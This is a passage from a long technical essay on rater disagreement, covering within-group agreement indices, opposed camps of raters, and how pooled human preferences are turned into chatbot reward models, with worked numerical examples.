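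Other datasets have similar levels of agreement across all their raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the safety of chatbot conversations, 0.27 for toxic comments, 0.29 for both offensive comments and doctors' communication with patients, and 0.44 for the politeness of emails. These figures don't show how much people within a demographic group agree. In the image data, though, separating the groups raised agreement by a few hundredths at most, so the low overall agreement there did not come from united groups that disagreed with each other.

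### Groups with the same average

Some studies find that demographic groups hardly differ. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 people to choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, where one action displayed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. For example, a manager frightened of layoffs can admit the fear to the team or hide it. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas.

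Raters from England, the United States and other countries all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. Excluding the very few ratings from people who chose "other" for gender, the largest gap for any trait was 6 percentage points, between the youngest raters and those aged 45 to 54 on empathy. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret this as some stability across demographic groups, but note that most raters came from the United States and Britain.

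These averages cover hundreds of different dilemmas, so two groups can have similar averages and still disagree about individual dilemmas. Suppose women choose the empathetic action in one dilemma and men reject it, and the reverse happens in the next. Both groups choose the empathetic action 50% of the time, but they disagree about both dilemmas. Taubenfeld and colleagues varied which action was preferable, so differences in opposite directions could partly cancel out. Comparing the groups dilemma by dilemma would reveal this, but ten raters per dilemma are too few to do it well.

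Even when groups have equal averages, people within each group can still disagree. Raters split evenly on some dilemmas and were nearly unanimous on others. For example, all of them advised a user to check their savings and work schedule before booking a trip in a five-minute flash sale. Taubenfeld and colleagues counted a dilemma as having high consensus if at least 80% of raters chose the same action. That threshold is reasonable for finding cases where a chatbot departs from majority opinion, but a vote of eight to two gives an r_WG of only 0.29, which counts as a lack of agreement in LeBreton and Senter's bands.

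### Predicting one person's ratings from their group

A group label might still help predict what a particular annotator will think. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) traces how researchers moved from predicting the majority's label to predicting each annotator's. In 2021, Kanclerz and colleagues found that even a few of a person's own annotations on highly controversial texts could greatly improve predictions. In 2022, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried both a separate model for each annotator and a shared model with a separate output for each. Neither approach requires data on annotators' age or ethnicity.

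In the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographics added nothing significant, and random groups did as well as real ones. But the effect of demographics may depend on the material. *Beyond Demographics* cites earlier research suggesting that annotators' characteristics matter most when the content concerns them, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments.

Xu and colleagues got better results from demographics. Their model contains several small networks, called experts, and uses the text and the annotator's identity and demographics to select which of them should predict the rating. On toxic comments, it predicted ratings more accurately than the competing models for every demographic group they examined. It also did well on offensive comments and doctors' communication. On chatbot safety, where demographics had little relation to the ratings, a fine-tuned language model did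 better.

This does not directly contradict Orlikowski and colleagues' findings. Xu and colleagues compared models with different designs, so part of the improvement may come from the design rather than the demographic information. Running the same model with shuffled demographic labels would separate the two effects. Demographic information was also especially likely to help on the toxicity data, because the model had no past ratings from many of the test annotators. Only 40% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% in the other four datasets.

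Demographics alone can be a poor guide to how a person will rate a text, even for a capable language model. Xu and colleagues prompted four such models to rate text as a person with given demographics would. On emails and doctors' communication, all four made larger errors on average than a baseline that always predicted the dataset's mean rating. The best model beat this baseline on the other three datasets, but it could have done so from the text alone.

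*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used what Reddit users had revealed about themselves to predict their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Demographic statements were more useful than any other kind of self-disclosure, but five of the user's earlier comments, chosen for their similarity to the case being judged, gave better predictions than any kind of self-disclosure. Using many or all of the user's posts gave worse predictions than using those five comments.

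## Responding when members of a group disagree

Groups of annotators have seldom agreed closely in the studies so far, so a developer who calculates r_WG will often get a low value. The best response to a low value depends on how the ratings are spread. Suppose three groups of eight people rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, the same chatbot answer, which bluntly tells a user that their business plan will fail.

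| Group | Ratings | Mean | Variance | r_WG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 4.25 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 1, 5, 5, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 3.71 | −0.86 |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 4, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

B and C have the same mean. In C, four people gave a 3 and the other four gave a 2 or a 4. In B, nobody gave a 3, and six of the eight gave a 1 or a 5.

Across the three groups, ICC(1) is 0.18 and ICC(2) is 0.64. By the usual benchmarks, that is a medium to large group effect with fairly reliable averages. A developer who looked only at these figures would miss the split in B, because both formulas use the average of the three variances, which is 1.5. Three groups with the same means and a variance of 1.5 each would have the same ICCs.

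### Low agreement and opposed camps

Chan distinguishes low agreement from high disagreement. Low agreement means that ratings spread widely around a single peak, without consensus, as in the scattered panel's ratings of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. High disagreement means that the group contains camps whose members agree with each other but not with the other camp, as in B. Chan thinks researchers confuse the two mainly because they don't look at the shape of the distribution.

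A negative r_WG is a sign that a group may contain camps, but a group with a positive r_WG can contain them too. Suppose eight people give the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another eight give 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Both groups have a mean of 3, a variance of 1.14 and an r_WG of 0.43, but the first is split into two camps, while six of the eight people in the second gave the middle rating.

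This is why a dispersion score needs a distribution with a single peak. A larger variance then means that people are less closely gathered around a common view, whereas with two camps the variance mostly measures the distance between them. In B, 94% of the squared distance from the mean comes from the gap between the camps and 6% from differences within them. If the camps moved further apart, the variance would rise even if each camp stayed as united as before.

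González-Romá (2011), in *Work Team Climate*, describes a theory by Brown and Kozlowski that treats uniformity and strength as separate dimensions. Uniformity is whether the ratings form one cluster or several, and strength is how close together the ratings within a cluster are. Group B has low uniformity and high strength. For such a group, González-Romá recommends counting the clusters, measuring the spread within each, and reporting where each lies on the scale. Group B has two clusters of four people, with means of 1.25 and 4.75 and a variance of 0.25 each.

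González-Romá concludes that every work unit has a climate, though some climates have a complex shape. James would say that B has no climate because its members share no perception. Under either view, a developer cannot describe B with a 3.

A chart of the ratings is the easiest way to find camps, which a vote between two answers would hide. With a small panel, though, gaps in the ratings can appear by chance. If eight people choose at random among five options, there is about a 17% chance that nobody picks the middle one.

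### What each group's ratings support

The table shows the conclusion about each group under each model for combining ratings. The consensus column covers two models, one for questions about the rater and one for questions about the group.

| Group | Additive model | Consensus model | Dispersion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Average of 4.25 | Shared rating of 4.25 | Variance of 0.21, so agreement is strong |
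| B | Average of 3.00, as a summary only | No group score | No single score, because there are two camps |
| C | Average of 3.00 | Shared rating of 3.00, but only just | Variance of 0.57, so agreement is fairly strong |

C narrowly passes the usual r_WG cutoff of 0.70. If one of the raters who gave a 3 had given a 2, r_WG would be 0.65. A developer should therefore call the result borderline and, if possible, collect more ratings.

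A and C can both have a dispersion score, but part of the gap between their scores comes from A's higher mean. The a_WG index, which adjusts for the mean, is 0.85 for A and 0.75 for C, a smaller difference in agreement than the one between their r_WG values of 0.89 and 0.71.

### Finding out why people disagree

Nijstad and colleagues argue that unexpectedly low agreement is not a "fatal flaw" in a well-designed study. Before deciding what to do with the variable, they recommend looking for the source of the disagreement, starting with the distribution of ratings in each group. The ratings may look random, form camps, or include one that differs greatly from the rest.

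If one member of a work team gives a very low rating for how safe it is to speak up, colleagues may be excluding that person. An annotator who disagrees with the rest of the panel may have misread the answer, or may be the only one who noticed a problem with it.

Nijstad and colleagues next suggest testing whether features such as a group's size, its diversity or how long its members have worked together predict the standard deviation of its ratings. Three groups are far too few for this, but a developer with a hundred panels could test whether disagreement is greater when the guidelines are vague or the topic is political. The analysis should also control for each panel's mean rating, because the mean limits how much the ratings can vary.

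Workplace research suggests some possible reasons for disagreement. González-Romá reports that perceptions were more alike in units whose leaders told members more about working practices and policies. The evidence on demographic diversity was inconsistent. Klein and colleagues found no link between diversity and agreement, but two other studies found less agreement about fairness in teams with a wider range of ages. It is therefore risky to predict whether a panel will agree from its demographic mix.

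The researcher can then try to predict which members deviate from their group's mean. Nijstad and colleagues suggest testing personal characteristics, a member's position in the team, and combinations of individual and team features. For example, a woman may answer differently from her teammates when she is the only woman in the team, but not when half the team are women. They recommend multilevel models because people in the same team are not independent.

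The analysis is more informative if it keeps the direction of each deviation. The deviations in B are −2, −2, −1, −2, 2, 2, 1 and 2. Their sizes are nearly equal, so a developer who records only size has almost no variation to explain. With the signs included, the developer might find that the four people who liked the blunt answer have all run a business and the other four have not. That would suggest the answer suits one kind of user and not another.

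Nijstad and colleagues consider redefining the variable only after that. If some groups agree more than others and each group's answers have a single peak, the researcher can treat the amount of agreement as a variable. According to Chan, a researcher might try to explain it, use it to predict performance, or hold it constant while testing whether the group's average predicts performance. If a group is split into camps, the camp may be a better unit of analysis than the group. Chan gives the example of a company division whose answers have several peaks because its departments differ. The researcher could then measure agreement within each department.

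Redefining a variable after seeing the data makes it easy to find a definition that fits. In *Dispersion-Composition Models in Multilevel Research*, Cole, Bedeian and colleagues (2011) begin their six-step procedure with theory, asking researchers to explain how, when and why the spread of members' scores would affect the outcome. A developer who planned to report a group's shared preference but then decided to report how divided the group is should disclose the change and test the new claim on new ratings.

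### Splitting a group into camps

LeBreton, James and Lindell proposed a way to handle negative r_WG values in *Recent issues regarding r WG*, by allowing for systematic disagreement between subgroups of raters. O'Neill explains the resulting index, pooled r_WG. The researcher calculates the variance within each subgroup, averages these variances with more weight for larger subgroups, and puts the result into the usual formula. B's camps each have a variance of 0.25, so:

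pooled r_WG = 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.88

The same eight ratings therefore have an r_WG of −0.86 when treated as one group and 0.88 when split into two camps. The higher figure means that people agree within each camp. It doesn't justify averaging the camps together, so the results to report are the camps' separate scores, 1.25 and 4.75.

The subgroups should also have similar variances. If everyone in one subgroup gives the same rating and people in an equally large subgroup answer as if at random, the pooled r_WG is 0.50, which describes neither subgroup. O'Neill suggests testing whether the variances differ and, if they do, reporting r_WG separately for each subgroup. With only four people per subgroup, the test is very weak, because one variance has to be about 15 times the other to differ significantly at the 5% level. It is better to report both variances than to rely on the test.

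A more serious problem is that splitting people by their ratings artificially raises measured agreement, because the developer groups people who gave similar ratings and then measures how similar those ratings are. Suppose a very large group answers at random, so that r_WG is 0. If the developer puts the lower half of the ratings in one camp and the upper half in the other, the pooled r_WG is 0.72, which passes the usual cutoff. The same procedure raises r_WG from 0.71 to 0.83 in C, where there is no sign of two camps.

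O'Neill warns that this can produce subgroups that reflect only chance, particularly when no theory identifies the subgroups in advance. To test whether B's camps are real, the developer can ask the same two sets of four people to rate another blunt answer. If the first set gives 1, 2, 1 and 1 and the second gives 5, 4, 5 and 5, the pooled r_WG is again 0.88, and the camps have predicted ratings that the developer did not use to create them. If the sets instead give 1, 4, 5, 2 and 5, 1, 2, 4, the pooled r_WG is −0.67, so the original camps do not reflect a lasting difference in taste.

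The developer could also have a reason to expect the split before seeing any ratings. Suppose they predicted that people who have run a business would like blunt feedback more, and four of the eight have run one. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, and two of them reproduce B's camps, one in the predicted direction and one in the opposite. An unrelated characteristic shared by four people would therefore match the camps about 3% of the time. If the developer tried 20 unrelated characteristics, each dividing the group in half independently of the others, there would be a 44% chance that at least one matched. Finding a matching characteristic after seeing the ratings is therefore much weaker evidence than predicting it.

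With more data, the developer can apply the shuffling test to subgroups chosen in advance. *Central tendency and matched difference approaches for assessing interrater agreement* describes a version with confidence intervals for the differences in r_WG, average deviation and ICC(1) between actual and random groups. If the developer chose the subgroups by looking at the ratings, they would have to repeat the same search for subgroups in each set of random ratings to make the comparison fair.

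Even if the camps are real, a small panel can't show how common each view is. Four people out of eight liked the blunt answer in B. If the eight were a random sample, the share of the population who like it could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. A developer may therefore have good evidence that two kinds of user exist but very little about which is the majority.

### Dropping groups or answers

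Some researchers exclude groups with low agreement. Nijstad and colleagues think this can be reasonable when only a few teams have very low agreement and the researcher is interested in the typical team. They cite a 2016 study by Chuang and colleagues that excluded teams with an r_WG below 0.50. Exclusion also has a theoretical justification if a group property exists only when members agree, because the study then has no value of that property to record for B.

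Removing B raises ICC(1) from 0.18 to 0.65 and ICC(2) from 0.64 to 0.94, and makes the difference between the groups' averages statistically significant. These results look much better, but no one in A or C has changed a rating, and the developer has lost the only evidence that people can be sharply divided about the answer.

Organizational researchers mostly advise against excluding groups whose members disagree. Cole and colleagues recommend using all the available data rather than removing groups that miss an arbitrary cutoff for agreement. Removing groups reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. It also narrows the range of agreement among the remaining groups, which makes any effects of agreement harder to detect. Cole and colleagues add that because researchers usually analyse only groups with high agreement, published results largely apply only to such groups.

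Simulations give some support to this advice. *Does Excluding Some Groups From Research Designs Improve Statistical Power?* (2012) examined the trade-off between having more groups and having more reliable ones, and concluded that exclusion is "mostly ill-advised". It simulated excluding very small or incomplete groups, so it offers only indirect evidence about excluding divided ones. In *On the usefulness of the ICC(1) and R WG index*, Biemann and Heidemeier found that statistical power depended on ICC(1) but not on the average r_WG. Dropping groups to raise the average r_WG may therefore not increase a study's power. It could help if it also raised ICC(1) enough to compensate for the lost groups, but the results would then describe a population without its divided groups.

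A developer can keep B in the report without giving it a consensus score, by listing averages for A and C and stating that B has no common view. Readers can then see how often panels failed to reach a shared preference. If 40 out of 100 panels were divided, reporting only the other 60 would give a very different impression.

Developers may also want to drop the answers on which annotators disagree. The organizational evidence is about dropping groups, so applying it to answers is an inference, but the same objection seems to hold. Suppose annotators agree about spelling and arithmetic but disagree about politics. Dropping the contested answers would leave the reward model with little information about politics, though users would still ask the chatbot about it. The remaining answers would also tend to be very good or very bad, since annotators' ratings are closest at those extremes.

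Dropping an answer is easier to justify when the answer has a fault, such as a missing paragraph or an ambiguous instruction. The fault is the reason for removing it, even if the developer found the fault because annotators disagreed. Where possible, the developer should correct the problem and collect new ratings. Any other exclusion should follow a rule chosen in advance.

### Whether the strength of agreement matters in itself

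Researchers who study climate strength ask whether the amount of agreement in a workplace has effects of its own. The main theory is that people behave more alike in a strong situation, where everyone understands what is expected. If all the nurses on a ward believe that safety comes first, they should follow the safety rules whatever their personalities. If they disagree about how much safety matters, perhaps only the careful ones will. The average view of safety should therefore predict a ward's accidents better when agreement is high. Statisticians call this an interaction between the level of the climate (its average) and its strength.

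There is some evidence for the theory. *Organizational Climate Profiles* (He, Payne and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 study by Lee and Dalal in which conscientiousness had a weaker relationship with safety behaviour where the safety climate was stronger. But the paper reports inconsistent results from four studies, in which the predicted interaction appeared in 7 of 12 tests, 3 of 6, 1 of 4 and none of 6. The total, 11 of 28, is more than expected by chance but far from a reliable pattern. González-Romá was more optimistic in an earlier review, partly because it counted the study with one success in four tests as support.

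Two meta-analyses also reach different conclusions. Keeler, Alaybek and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Climate Strength Knot*, combined 81 samples and found little support for the simple interaction. They found some evidence that strength was related to outcomes when the climate's average was high, and some evidence of more complicated interactions. *A Meta-Analysis Integrating 25 Years of Diversity Climate Research* combined 109 samples on whether employees see their workplace as fair and inclusive, and found that climate strength did affect how closely the climate was related to outcomes. The theory may hold for some kinds of climate and not for others.

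A group's average limits its spread, so an apparent effect of agreement may be an effect of the average. Cole and colleagues show this with 79 work groups in a manufacturing company. Groups that felt more united also agreed more about how united they were (the correlation between average and spread was −0.70). The interaction between average and spread seemed to predict how negative the group's mood was seven months later, but it was no longer significant when they allowed for a curved relationship between the average and mood.

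Their other example, which covered 75 teams at a company based in Germany, had a different result. Employees rated how actively their manager watched for mistakes and corrected them. A team's average rating and the spread of its ratings were almost unrelated. Teams whose members disagreed more about their manager received higher performance ratings, even after Cole and colleagues took the average into account. The interaction between average and spread also remained significant when they allowed for curved relationships. Disagreement therefore does not always mean that a group is functioning badly. One possible explanation is that good managers adjust their supervision to each person's needs, though the study did not test this.

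He and colleagues tried to avoid the problems with interactions by sorting 302 workgroups and 107 organizations into types with similar averages and similar agreement. They found four to six types, depending on the sample and the kind of climate. Groups with strong and favourable climates tended to have better outcomes than groups with weaker and less favourable ones. But these types differ in both average and agreement, so the comparison can't show that agreement affected the outcomes. Showing that would require comparing types with the same average but different levels of agreement.

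González Romá and Hernández Baeza (2014), in *Climate uniformity*, also studied camps separately from general lack of agreement. They followed 141 bank branches and asked employees how much support they received from the organization. Branches with camps, meaning two or more loose clusters of opinion, tended to have more conflict about tasks and worse communication than branches with a single cluster, even after accounting for the average, the strength of agreement and their interaction. Camps were related to worse performance only through worse communication. The result supports Chan's view that a variance leaves out something important about a divided group.

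These effects may not carry over to annotators who work alone, because they don't have to communicate with each other. Agreement still affects how well an average predicts one person's rating. The standard deviation of ratings for the blunt answer is about 0.5 points in A, 0.8 in C and 1.9 in B. A developer who used the average to predict the rating of another person from the same population would typically be off by about four times as much in B as in A.

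## Turning the ratings into a reward signal

A deeply divided group can still produce an ordinary-looking reward model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 40% prefer answer B by 2 points. The probability of choosing A is 0.88 for raters who prefer A and 0.12 for those who prefer B. A therefore wins 57.6% of the votes (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12), and the fitted gap between the answers is ln(0.576/0.424), or 0.31.

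As with the lukewarm and divided countries, pooled training gives the same result for this divided population as for one in which everyone is nearly indifferent, preferring A by 0.31 points.

The next stage of training can turn this small gap into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Under the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/w), where w is the weight of the penalty. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often and w is 0.1, a gap of 0.31 raises the odds to about 22 to 1, so the chatbot gives A about 96% of the time. This hardly matters to people who are nearly indifferent, but in the divided population, 40% of users would almost always get the answer they clearly like less.

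### Asking the same people twice

Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. If people answer independently each time, 79% of raters in the divided population give the same answer twice (0.88² + 0.12²), compared with 51% in the nearly indifferent one.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns this into a general measure by comparing how often two different people disagree with how often one person contradicts themselves. The difference between these rates is exactly half the "persistent disagreement", the variance between people in their underlying leanings. In the divided population, two people disagree 49% of the time and one person contradicts themselves 21% of the time, so lasting differences between people account for 28 percentage points of the disagreement. In the nearly indifferent population, both rates are 49%, so the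 difference is zero.

Asking 36 raters twice would probably be enough for a split this sharp, since the standard error of the repeat rate is only about 7 or 8 percentage points. Weaker splits need more data. The raters must also have forgotten their first answer, because people who repeat it from memory look more committed than they are.

A 50–50 vote can come from people who are all torn, from two committed camps of equal size, or from people who would have answered "neither". Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated votes can't measure how many people are in the last group, but an option to abstain can. In their simulations, a developer needed both repeated votes and an abstention option to choose reliably among averaging out noise, personalizing the chatbot and asking users for more information. They tested this only on artificial data, with 512 single votes and up to 64 repeats for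 each comparison.

### Why pooling votes is not averaging preferences

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 3 points. A wins 52.6% of the votes, so the reward model scores A about 0.1 higher than B. But the average preference for A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so raters prefer B on average.

The two results differ because a strong preference has a limited effect on a vote. Someone who prefers A by 1 point chooses it 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above an even chance. Someone who prefers B by 3 points chooses it 95% of the time, 45 percentage points above an even chance. The second preference is three times as strong but moves the vote only about twice as far. The same limit applies to the low-income students' preferences in the Pell Grant example.

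The average of −0.2 is meaningful only if one person's 3 points represent three times as strong a preference as another's 1 point. The Bradley-Terry scale measures only how consistently people choose. The 30% may choose B so consistently because they care a lot about it, or because they read the answers more carefully. If they are just more careful, the average gives no reason to prefer B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person described by a pooled reward model a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices but may not match any real person's. They assume that preferences are comparable between people and measure how much average satisfaction is lost when developers see only users' comparisons between answers. Suppose users choose their best possible answer over their worst possible one 99.3% of the time, and each user makes only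 one comparison. Then no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the average satisfaction that a developer who knew everyone's preferences could achieve.

Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit, but Nash learning from human feedback reaches it by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much satisfaction users of a typical chatbot lose.

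### The Borda count

When there are more than two answers, the scores fitted in pooled training rank them by Borda count, a voting rule based on the average share of votes each answer wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes according to their ranking.

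| Answer | Votes won against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have gotten the highest reward. The reward for an answer therefore depends partly on which other answers people compared it with.

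B is a defensible winner, since everyone ranks it first or second. But a developer who fits a reward model chooses the Borda count implicitly, as An and Du noted, usually without having decided to use any voting rule.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average preference when raters' departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and equally spread out for each. This condition could hold when people differ only through random error. It fails if half the raters love a blunt answer and half hate it while everyone feels much the same about the alternatives. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average preference from comparisons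 alone.

### What happens when developers train on contested ratings

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score two answers closer together when people disagree about which is better. They used two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. Not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most disagreements involved matters such as length, level of detail or an ambiguous request, rather than rater mistakes.

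Their reward models used Llama 3, a language model from 2024. One model, trained on combined helpfulness scores on a five-point scale, scored two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed which was better, and 0.86 points apart when most raters called them a tie. The average gap for all contested pairs was 1.22, about halfway between those two figures. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

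Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap predicts that people disagree. For reward models that give each answer a single score, it did slightly worse than guessing.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), a newer study of hate speech, found a similar problem in models that classify posts, though it didn't test reward models. It compared a model trained on majority labels with one trained on the proportions of raters choosing each label. Both were right about 80% of the time on posts where all three raters agreed and 58% of the time on the others. This drop is partly expected, because when raters split two to one, one of the three also disagrees with the majority label. More worryingly, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it made mistakes on posts that raters divided between "hateful" and "offensive".

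### Discarding acceptable answers

A rater who votes for one answer may still find another acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three chatbot answers to each of 107 prompts. Raters could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. On a prompt about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three raters accepted the winning answer, which gave practical advice, but two also accepted another that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

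Only three people judged each prompt, so two were enough for a majority. Raters accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-accepted answers, and Chua and colleagues found 79%. Their result is therefore good evidence that the raters were willing to accept several answers, but weak evidence that they agreed on which ones. The raters' written explanations give some further reason to think they accepted answers deliberately.

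The study shows a limit of forced choices, which would have recorded a winner for every prompt even if raters were happy with all three answers. In 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, so picking a single winner would have been arbitrary. The study did not train a reward model or try to represent Malaysia as a whole.

### Changing who rates and how disagreements count

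In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models directly on several versions of the same ratings, without a separate reward model, and used another AI model to score how toxic their outputs were.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
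|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement gave the worst result, but it probably left very little data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative because both produce one label per answer. Averaging did better than majority voting, which was hardly better than using one person's rating. This suggests that the size of a minority, or the strength of its ratings, carries useful information.

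The results don't show that keeping every rating represents people better. The researchers aimed for lower toxicity and did not ask the participants whether they preferred the resulting chatbots.

The choice of raters affected toxicity less than the choice of how to combine their ratings. Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's, while the choice between keeping every rating and taking the majority rating made a difference of 0.084. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38 within each group. A group's ratings can therefore shift a chatbot's behaviour in a consistent direction even if its members disagree a lot.

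### Matching the signal to the claim

A developer can choose a reward signal that fits the claim they want to make about the group. The table pairs the main kinds of signal with Chan's composition models. These pairings are inferred from Chan's definitions, not from research on reward models.

| Signal | Composition model | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | Additive, as a summary of votes. Direct or referent-shift consensus if raters agree on the question they answered. | Comparisons, with several raters on at least some of them to check agreement |
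| Separate group rewards | The same models, applied to each group | Group membership for both raters and users, and enough comparisons from the smallest group |
| A reward distribution | Dispersion | Several raters per answer, and judgments of single answers as well as comparisons |
| Individual rewards and a voting rule | Additive, with the formula stated openly | Several comparisons from each identified rater |

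Existing datasets often lack the information that these signals require. *Whose Gold?* (2026) looked for datasets in which different people had judged the same item and each judgment had a rater ID. PRISM has only one rater per conversation, and HelpSteer2 came with combined scores and no record of who gave them, although Zhang and colleagues did release the separate ratings. *Whose Gold?* therefore relies on MultiPref, which has four raters per comparison. PRISM can still help a developer learn individual tastes, because each person rated many answers, but it can't show whether two people agree about the same answer.

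### One reward for everyone

A single reward takes few resources and works well when raters agree. If they don't, the developer can at least keep the proportions of raters' answers, as Coyne recommends. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that proportions produce smaller gaps between rewards than majority labels do, which makes the reward model less overconfident. But a gap of 0.31 can still mean either indifference or division among raters.

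### Separate group rewards

With separate rewards, the developer fits one reward model to each group's comparisons and uses the one for the user's group. This can help a lot if people agree within each group but the groups want different things. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one wants only answer A while the other wants only answer B. Any fixed mix of the two answers satisfies 50% of people on average, while giving each group its own answer satisfies everyone.

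Users belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, and most would have too few raters for a separate model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by keeping a mix of answers for each group. When a user belongs to several groups, the method combines those groups' mixes, then updates them from the user's choice. It needs only one comparison per user and learns the chatbot's behaviour without a reward model.

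The method's guarantee is strongest when a group agrees. If nearly all members share a favourite answer that the chatbot is allowed to give, the group eventually becomes almost as satisfied as it would be with its best single answer. But the worst-case limit on what comparisons can achieve still applies within a group whose members are divided.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst-served group would have got 8% more satisfaction from the best fixed choice than from their method, compared with 28% more for Nash learning without groups. They also tested the method on ratings of answers to a question, but a language model generated those ratings.

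If a group makes up 5% of a random sample, the sample has to be 20 times as large as one drawn entirely from that group to provide the same number of the group's comparisons. The developer must also know which groups a user belongs to, which may require sensitive information. And if people in a demographic group agree with each other barely more than they agree with outsiders, as in the ratings of AI-generated images, a separate reward for that group still pools people with differing views, and it is based on less data.

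### A reward distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. Their simplest version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that a rater chooses A is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. A large σ should indicate that people disagree widely about the answer. Another version learns the probability of each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two groups of raters at opposite ends of the scale, which a mean and standard deviation cannot.

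A developer can use the distribution to avoid divisive answers by training the chatbot on a low point in each answer's range instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that combined ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The version with fixed scores did so for 13% using a low point in the range, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions, so the result may not carry over to disagreements between people's values.

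Comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread, however many are collected. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, people choose A 76% of the time. If A's mean and both standard deviations are 10 instead, they still choose A 76% of the time, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change how often people choose each option.

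Fang and colleagues solve this by having a judge compare answers and also say whether each one clears a low bar and a high bar, which serve as fixed reference points. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 84% of people say an answer clears the low bar and 16% say it clears the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

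In the experiments, reward models with these extra judgments were usually more accurate than the alternatives. But other AI models, rather than the raters, made the judgments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about good answers already in those models, and the estimated spread may not match how much people disagree. A developer making a claim about a human group should ask the group's members to judge the two bars.

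Even when scaled correctly, the spread reflects both lasting disagreement between people and inconsistency in each person's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest splitting the variance into a part due to inconsistent answers, estimated from consistency checks, and a part due to people who answer consistently but differ from each other. Only the second part is evidence of how divided the group is.

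Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward distributions can be used to identify contested pairs. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, their best models ranked the contested pair as more divisive 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2 (guessing would give 50%). These models did better than single scores, but they would still miss many disagreements.

### Individual rewards and a voting rule

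A developer can also learn a reward model for each rater and combine them openly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes an efficient way to do this. The developer first learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons, then models each rater's reward as a weighted sum of these functions. For example, if one function scored warmth and another bluntness, two raters could differ in how much weight they put on each. In practice, the functions may not have such clear meanings.

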